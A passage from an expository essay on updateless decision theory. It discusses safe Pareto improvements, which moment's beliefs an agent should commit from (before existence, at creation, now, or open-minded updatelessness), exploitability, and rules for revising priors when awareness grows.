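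With a safe Pareto improvement, agents may still fail to agree, but they lose less when they do. It changes a game so that every player does at least as well as in the original, however the players would have played it. In Chicken, the drivers could agree that whenever they would have crashed, they will both stop at the last moment and each give up something worth 5 to them. The two agents with *q* = 0.95 would then lose 5 each instead of 10, without having to settle who should have swerved or whose prior was better.

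The improvement is safe only if the agreement doesn't change how the drivers play. If they treat a crash as having a payoff of −5, committing is worth −5(1 − *q*), which beats −1 whenever *q* is above 0.8. Drivers with *q* between 0.8 and 0.9, who would previously have given way, would now commit. Each driver must therefore keep choosing as if a crash had a payoff of −10, and must be able to convince the other that it is doing so.

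Both drivers also have to accept the substitute before they reach the point of crashing, so they need to commit to it early. Making this commitment in ignorance is much less dangerous than committing to dare, because it leaves neither driver worse off if their guesses about each other are wrong. Soto gives safe Pareto improvements as an example of something people could teach a new AI system that was about to make a naive commitment. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, published a research agenda on safe Pareto improvements in April 2026.

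## Which moment's beliefs should the commitment be made from?

An updateless agent does not need to rush to commit itself, because it can act as if it had made a commitment in the past and work out later what that commitment would have been. But the instruction "follow the policy your prior favours" is incomplete until we specify which past moment's beliefs count as the prior.

Consistency over time doesn't determine which moment's beliefs an agent should commit from. Suppose Omega tosses its coin on Tuesday morning, and three agents fix their priors at different times. The first fixes its prior on Monday, gives heads a probability of 0.5, values a policy of paying at $450, and pays. The second waits until Tuesday night, after a usually reliable friend has reported heads. It gives heads a probability of 0.95, values paying at 0.05 × $1,000 − 0.95 × $100 = −$45, and refuses. The third waits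 until Wednesday, when it sees for itself that the coin landed heads, values paying at −$100, and also refuses. After fixing their priors, all three stick to their plans and never want to rewrite themselves. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport's theorem about choosing a whole policy applies to all three, because it holds for any prior that satisfies policy fairness.

The agents can't settle the matter by judging one another either, because switching to Wednesday's beliefs would lose $450 according to Monday's, and switching to Monday's would lose $100 according to Wednesday's.

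The self-modification argument can be used against every starting point except the earliest. Monday's prior already includes whatever the agent had learned by Monday, and the agent's Sunday self might have wanted to stop it from acting on some of that, just as its Monday self wants to stop it from acting on the result of the coin flip. But an earlier self's wish to bind a later one doesn't bind it unless the earlier self acted on that wish, and knowing less doesn't by itself make the earlier self a better judge.

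After a week of talking to many updateless decision theorists, Cole Wyeth reports in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* that they disagree about how far back to go. He discusses three possibilities: before the agent existed, at or shortly after its creation, and now. A fourth, open-minded updatelessness, is to keep the original moment but judge it with the concepts the agent has today.

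### Before the agent existed

Wyeth thinks the strong and perhaps original view is that an agent should commit from the earliest possible moment, even one before it existed, because others may have reasoned about its code when deciding whether to create it. Suppose a maker will build an agent only if the maker predicts that the agent will hand over $100 of the first $1,000 it earns. Once the agent is running, handing over the money can't help bring it into existence. But under beliefs that leave open whether the agent will exist, a policy of paying is worth $900 and refusing is worth nothing, since the maker never builds an agent that would refuse. The problem resembles Parfit's hitchhiker, with creation in place of the rescue.

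The drawback is that an agent that doesn't exist has observed nothing, so it would have to choose by pure reason alone. Wyeth expects this to magnify any fault in the prior, and he doubts that any class of priors is really safe unless it encodes near-perfect knowledge of our universe. The agent that refuses Omega for the sake of the lizards is an example of how this could go wrong.

Someone might answer that the agent should aim to do well across all mathematically possible universes, which the physicist Max Tegmark believes are all real. Wyeth sees no direct reason to believe in them, and regards such collections of universes as something agents reason about to succeed in the real one. Even if the others exist, he doubts that a practical agent could form preferences over all of them, and he expects agents that care only about our universe to outcompete agents that care about every universe.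 Someone could accept this prediction about which agents will survive and still think that the earliest prior is the right one.

### At the agent's creation

One option is for the agent to go back only as far as its creation, or to shortly afterwards, when it knows the basic facts about its universe. By then, at least, an agent with beliefs exists. A new agent can't think through every possible commitment at once, and Wyeth suggests that this is why it makes commitments retroactively, when it has had time to see which are valuable, instead of making them all at the start. On his account, updatelessness is partly a way of coping with limited computing power.

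Such an agent refuses to give its maker the $100, because it already knew at its creation that it existed. It also forgoes any benefit that depends on treating as uncertain something it knew from the start. Meacham considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent knows from its creation what is in both boxes. An agent that binds itself by those beliefs takes both boxes, and a good predictor will have left the box for the larger prize empty. Meacham doesn't fault the agent for this, because it never expected that taking one box would make it rich. Someone who favours an earlier starting point will reply that the agent's first beliefs already included too much information.

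Under Meacham's own theory, from 2010, an agent should act as it would have bound itself to act given its initial beliefs. But he is uncomfortable with using the first beliefs an agent actually had, because it seems arbitrary to single out the first set instead of, say, the last. He prefers the beliefs the agent *ought* to have if it had no evidence, which it may never have held at any moment in its life. If only one such set is reasonable, all agents start from it; otherwise, different agents may start from different sets.

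Meacham also gives a version for agents that are unsure what their initial beliefs were. It scores a policy π by

Σ *c*(*P*ᵢ) × EU(π under *P*ᵢ),

where the *P*ᵢ are the priors the agent might have had and *c*(*P*ᵢ) is its present probability that it had each one. If an agent thinks its prior was equally likely to have given heads a probability of 0.5 or 0.95, paying Omega is worth ½ × $450 + ½ × (−$45) = $202.50, so it pays. It uses its current knowledge to find out what its prior was, but not to decide how likely heads is. This is a modest step towards letting later knowledge correct the starting point, though on this version the agent is only recovering beliefs it once had.

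### Now

Wyeth proposes instead that the agent commit now, using everything it currently knows. He calls the result "Son of EDT", the agent that a follower of evidential decision theory (EDT) would turn itself into. This is the most natural choice for an updateful agent, since it can make the change for reasons it already has. Son of EDT will pay Omega in future muggings, but not in one it already knew it had lost when it made the commitment. Wyeth thinks it reasonable to ask only that an agent succeed on problems it anticipated. He expects Son of EDT to do no worse than an updateless agent, except perhaps in "boundary conditions" around its creation.

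Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes the successor that an agent using causal decision theory (CDT) would write. Suppose the agent writes the successor's code at seven o'clock. If Omega examines the successor at one minute past seven, the successor takes only the closed box in Newcomb's problem. If Omega examined the parent at one minute to seven and worked out what successor it would write, the successor takes both boxes. Omega can predict equally well in both cases, but at seven o'clock the parent can affect only the later prediction. Any agents that the successor creates will also treat seven o'clock as special.

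Son of EDT's cutoff depends on what the agent has learned. If Omega filled the closed box before seven and the agent hasn't seen inside, an evidential decision theorist still regards taking only that box as good news about its contents. So Son of EDT can benefit even from a prediction Omega has already made.

These dividing lines look arbitrary to anyone except the agent that draws them. Two agents with the same values and the same evidence may treat Omega differently for the rest of their lives because one thought of rewriting itself a day before the other. An agent also has to settle on one particular moment to commit from. If it kept applying the rule "always commit from now", it would simply be updateful, because "now" keeps moving forward.

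Wyeth worries that this moment could come too soon. If an agent is free to rewrite itself, it may begin as soon as someone switches it on, when it knows almost nothing. Committing now is then the same as committing at its creation, with the same problems. The agent might have to do a lot of mathematics before it concludes that it should rewrite itself, though, and it would then at least know that mathematics when it made the change. Wyeth adds that giving a new agent the tools to modify itself is unsafe under any decision theory, unless people can undo the changes and restart it. He also admits that Son of EDT isn't a clean theory, because the agent might make a series of increasingly arcane changes and end up with a policy that nobody can summarise.

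He nevertheless doubts that people can arrive at anything better, since anyone who debates decision theory is already using all they know to work out which policy would make the best agent. Someone designing an agent is in the same position, except that the designer's "now" is the moment the agent is created. The designer can commit the agent using well-informed beliefs instead of whatever the agent would have believed when it first started running.

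The three starting points lead to different behaviour, assuming that Omega tosses its coins after the agent's creation:

| Beliefs used | Omega's coin, toss still to come | Omega's coin, agent knows it landed heads | The maker's $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent existed | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| At its creation | Pays | Pays | Refuses |
| Now | Pays | Refuses | Refuses |

If computing power is not a constraint, an agent's current beliefs give it no reason to delay committing, because its policy can specify a different action for each observation it might make. But the policy can cover only possibilities the agent has thought of.

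### The original moment with today's concepts

In *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and Sylvester Kollin ask what an updateless agent should do after *awareness growth*, which means conceiving of a possibility for the first time. For example, someone playing a board game might discover a crucial rule halfway through. Macé and his coauthors use "time 0" to mean the moment whose beliefs the agent relied on when it decided to become updateless.

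A *closed-minded* agent ignores the discovery and keeps to its plan. This is consistent over time, but the plan may be terrible if the prior left out something important. It may also be impossible to follow, since a newly discovered rule could forbid a move in the plan. An *open-minded* agent replaces its prior with the one it now thinks it should have had at time 0, given everything it can now conceive of. It then follows the best policy under the new prior, among those that fit what it has already done. It does not condition on its observations.

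The difference from conditioning matters in the original counterfactual mugging, where the agent first hears of Omega after the coin has landed. If the agent had never conceived of such a being, its prior did not cover the game. An open-minded agent asks what probability it should have given to Omega and to each side of the coin before the toss. It leaves the news that the coin landed heads out of this new prior, because that news is not a new concept. It then pays if nothing else in the new prior outweighs Omega's offer.

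This still doesn't specify when time 0 was. If the agent became updateless on Wednesday, after seeing heads, open-mindedness gives it no reason to pay. The proposal makes more sense as an addition to whichever starting point we choose.

### Alice and the predictor

The main example is a game of Chicken with the payoffs used earlier for Alice and Bob, but Alice now plays against a predictor that moves first. An ordinary predictor foresees her whole policy and makes the best reply to it. If she would swerve after seeing it dare, it dares and she gets −1. If she would dare anyway, it swerves and she gets 0. Alice has considered only ordinary predictors, so she adopts the policy of always daring.

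Then the predictor dares, which she had believed impossible. It now occurs to her that it might be a "crazy" predictor that dares no matter what she does. Despite the name, such a predictor need not be irrational. It might have misread her policy or acted on an idea of fairness that she has never come across.

Let *p* be the probability that Alice now thinks she should have assigned, at time 0, to the predictor being crazy. Always daring is worth 0 against an ordinary predictor and −10 against a crazy one, so its expected value is −10*p*. Swerving when dared is worth −1 against either. The open-minded Alice therefore switches to swerving when dared if *p* is above 0.1. For example, if she thinks she should have considered the two kinds of predictor equally likely, always daring is worth −5, so she swerves.

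An updateful Alice would swerve whatever *p* was, because once the predictor has dared, she gets −10 if she dares and −1 if she swerves. The open-minded Alice still dares if *p* is 0.05, since always daring is then worth −0.5. She does so even though only a crazy predictor would have dared against that policy, which means she is about to crash. Being open-minded lets her correct a prior that left something out, but she still takes the losses that an updateless agent accepts for the sake of other branches.

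An ordinary predictor can turn her open-mindedness against her. Suppose *p* is 0.5. The predictor foresees that if it dares, Alice will think of crazy predictors, revise her prior and swerve. So it dares in order to give her the idea. The possible results are:

| What Alice does after the new possibility occurs to her | Against an ordinary predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Average if *p* is 0.5 |
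|---|---|---|---|
| Drives on | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| Swerves | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Macé, Clifton and Kollin call an agent *exploitable* if an adversary can gain by making the agent aware of something, and the agent then does worse against that adversary, by its own new standards, than it would have under its old policy. Alice is exploitable here because an ordinary predictor that dares gets her to accept −1 instead of 0.

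They define two versions of open-minded updatelessness. In the *ex-ante optimal* version, the agent always follows the policy that is best under its revised prior, even if this makes it exploitable. In the *unexploitable* version, it does the same unless the revision would make it exploitable, in which case it keeps its old policy. With *p* at 0.5, Alice swerves under the first version and drives on under the second.

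No rule can satisfy both requirements in every problem, because in this one the only unexploitable policy is to drive on and the only optimal one is to swerve. The conflict can arise whenever an adversary can reveal something that changes the agent's mind, and the change hurts the agent in worlds with that adversary but helps it on average across all worlds.

The three authors prefer the first version because they think the second gives too much importance to avoiding exploitation. With *p* at 0.5, the unexploitable Alice gains 1 against ordinary predictors and loses 9 against crazy ones. Swerving would get her −1, which already includes what ordinary predictors take from her. If she had known about both kinds from the start, she would have chosen to swerve when dared, and ordinary predictors would have exploited that too. I find this persuasive as long as she trusts *p*, but an adversary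 that can influence both her awareness and her estimate of *p* could do more damage.

Some readers thought the example needed no new theory. Alice could have started by giving some probability to a "catch-all", the hypothesis that something she hadn't thought of was true. If she had given it 15 per cent and expected a crash in that case, always daring would have been worth −1.5, and she would not have adopted the policy. A catch-all can prevent some bad commitments. But once a specific possibility occurs to her, she still has to decide whether to judge her policy by the vague prior or by a more detailed one.

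Kokotajlo suspected that the commitment race would return. An opponent could threaten Alice in some outlandish way, expecting the threat to enlarge her awareness and lead her to give in. The reply is that she gives in only if she thinks a fully aware version of herself would have chosen to. This shows that open-mindedness need not leave her worse off than full awareness would, but not that the race ends, because full awareness would not end it either. Alice can at least avoid overestimating *p* by counting an opponent that behaves outrageously only because it expects her to yield as an ordinary predictor, since it would have swerved if she had been going to drive on.

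An open-minded agent may also prefer to become closed-minded. *Open-Minded Updatelessness* suggests that this happens only if open-mindedness takes more computing power, the agent expects open-mindedness to lead to beliefs or preferences it doesn't currently endorse, or others treat the two kinds of agent differently. Others might do so because a closed-minded policy is easier to simulate and so works better as a commitment. This last condition is likely to hold in a game of Chicken, so the agent may lack self-endorsement in the kind of problem the theory was meant for.

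### Probabilities for new possibilities

Everything in Alice's case depends on *p*, so she needs some way to set it. Conditioning can't help, because her old prior had no place for a crazy predictor. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule known as *reverse Bayesianism*, which preserves the relative probabilities of possibilities the agent already knew about. If A and B are incompatible, then

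P′(A) / P′(B) = P(A) / P(B),

where P is the old prior and P′ the new one. If Alice had given probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to two kinds of ordinary predictor and now gave 0.5 to a crazy one, the first two would fall to 0.3 and 0.2. But the rule places no direct requirement on the probability of the new possibility, and that is the number she needs.

The rule also has counterexamples. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, recounts one from the philosopher Anna Mahtani. You are staying with Bob, who rents his flat, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You think the singer is equally likely to be Bob or the landlord, and so equally likely to be a tenant or the landlord. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. The rule requires the landlord to remain exactly as likely as Bob and as "a tenant". Bob must then be as likely as "a tenant",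 which leaves no probability for another tenant.

Pettigrew adds a case that doesn't rely on overlapping descriptions. You give a probability of 1/3 each to your friend Jan being a liberal, a centrist or a conservative. You then learn that there are two schools of liberalism. You might reasonably switch to giving 1/4 to each of the four positions, since you would have done so if you had known about all four at the start. This makes "liberal" twice as likely as "conservative", when before they were equally likely.

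He then takes six arguments for conditioning and asks what each implies when an agent's awareness grows instead of its evidence. The arguments all agree about evidence, but they support three different rules for awareness:

- *Anything Goes* places no constraint on the new probabilities.
- *Weak Reflection* requires the old probabilities to be a weighted average of those the agent might adopt later.
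- *Conservatism* requires the agent to keep its old probabilities for everything it had already considered.

Anything Goes comes from arguments that tell an agent to revise its beliefs by whichever plan has the highest expected value. Alice can't consciously plan how to respond to the idea of a crazy predictor without already having the idea. Pettigrew thinks the plan can instead be a disposition she may have without knowing it. But her prior still can't give the plan an expected value, because the worlds in it don't specify how her awareness will grow. Weak Reflection constrains very little, since any odd revision becomes acceptable if we suppose that the agent would have made an equally odd one in the opposite direction had it thought of something else. Conservatism follows only when the new possibilities divide up old ones, as with the two schools of liberalism. A crazy predictor isn't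 a kind of ordinary predictor, so for Alice the same arguments support nothing stronger than Anything Goes.

Alice has a reason not to leave *p* at zero. If she is still certain that her opponent is ordinary, she will pay $1 for a ticket that returns $1 if the opponent is ordinary and nothing if it is crazy. She can't gain from this bet and might lose. Pettigrew uses such bets to show that someone who discovers a new possibility may be rationally required to revise their beliefs. The bets show that *p* should be above zero, but Alice needs to know whether it is above 0.1.

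Even Conservatism applies only while the old prior keeps its authority. Pettigrew thinks a prior typically loses its authority when someone realises that they would have set it differently if they had been aware of the new possibility from the start. An open-minded agent asks almost the same question, but Pettigrew is describing when people abandon their priors, and he says that no norm governs when they should. Usually only part of the prior loses its authority. When you learn of a new political position, you may rethink Jan's politics but not your estimate of how many white rhinos are left in the wild.

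This weakens one reason for keeping the prior fixed. An agent normally judges a proposed new prior by its old one and finds that switching would lose expected utility. It can't make that calculation in advance for a prior over possibilities it has never considered. Once it becomes aware of a new possibility, it can still use the old prior to rank the policies that prior covers, but the old prior leaves out the new possibility, so the ranking isn't an independent reason to ignore the discovery.

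In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson denies that the agent needs to replace its prior. She argues that awareness growth only makes existing beliefs finer-grained, because an agent's possibilities always include a catch-all. In her example, someone who has never heard of short stories wonders whether a wrapped book is a novel or a collection of poems. When the person learns about short stories, they divide up the catch-all, and the total set of possibilities stays the same.

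If de Canson is right and the catch-all probability stays fixed, *p* could not exceed it. If Alice gave 5 per cent to "something I haven't thought of", she could give at most 5 per cent to a crazy predictor, so she should keep driving on. With a catch-all of 30 per cent, she might change her policy. Many philosophers reject this approach because they see no principled way to assign a probability to a hypothesis whose content one doesn't know, but de Canson thinks their argument fails. Even if she is right, a fully closed-minded agent would gain little from her view unless its original policy already covered the case where the catch-all turned out to contain something specific.

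### Hindsight and the regress

Alice thought of crazy predictors because she had just seen a predictor choose to dare. If the idea had come to her in the abstract, she might have given it a probability of 1 per cent. With the other car speeding towards her, one half may seem more reasonable. She is supposed to ignore that evidence, but it can affect her judgment of what she "should have" believed.

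Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, study a related problem for agents that do condition on their evidence. A standard Bayesian whose prior includes the true hypothesis will almost surely converge on the truth. They show that several earlier proposals for adding hypotheses later, including a retroactive one, lose this guarantee even if the agent has formulated the true hypothesis.

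The danger is that an agent can keep inventing false hypotheses to fit past data. Suppose an agent believes that a coin is fair, watches ten tosses, and then invents the hypothesis that the coin had to land in exactly that order. The probability of the data is 1 under the new hypothesis and 1/1,024 if the coin is fair. If the agent acts as though it had given the new hypothesis a prior probability of 1 per cent before the tosses, conditioning on them raises that probability to about 91 per cent. The next toss may refute the hypothesis, but the agent can then invent another.

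Sterkenburg and de Heide restore a version of the guarantee for a forward-looking agent. This agent treats a new hypothesis as if it had predicted past data exactly as well as the agent itself did, and also limits the prior probability that new hypotheses can receive. In the example, the new hypothesis stays at 1 per cent until further tosses arrive. The theorem doesn't cover an open-minded updateless agent, which compares policies without conditioning on its data. But it suggests that Alice could, as a precaution, count the predictor's move as the source of her idea and give it no further weight when she sets *p*.

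That precaution requires her to separate new concepts from new evidence. This is especially hard in mathematics, where an agent may first think of a statement while reading its proof. The agent would then have to work out how likely the statement should have seemed without the proof, and there is no accepted method for setting such logical priors. Macé, Clifton and Kollin leave this problem aside because any theory that relies on logical priors faces it.

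Alice may also change her mind about how to set priors. Suppose that each day she asks what she should have believed at time 0 and gets a definite answer. On Friday she divides her probability equally between ordinary and crazy predictors, so *p* is 1/2 and she resolves to swerve. On Saturday she notices that crazy predictors come in two kinds, those that err and those that enjoy crashing, so she gives each of the three kinds an equal share and *p* becomes 2/3. On Sunday she decides that she should consider how predictors come to exist instead of giving equal shares. She thinks that few would survive if they liked to crash, so she sets *p* at 0.05 and goes back to always daring.

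*Open-Minded Updatelessness* allows for changes of this kind and expresses hope that the theory can be extended to cover them, but acknowledges that suitable principles for logical priors may not exist. The regress would end if there were exactly one rational prior, as Hedden believes, and the agent could find it. Otherwise the agent has to act on the principles it accepts at the time. It uses its evidence from time 0 but its present concepts and standards, so its earlier self can't know which policy it has committed to. To predict the agent's behavior, an opponent has to foresee which concepts and standards the agent will later adopt.
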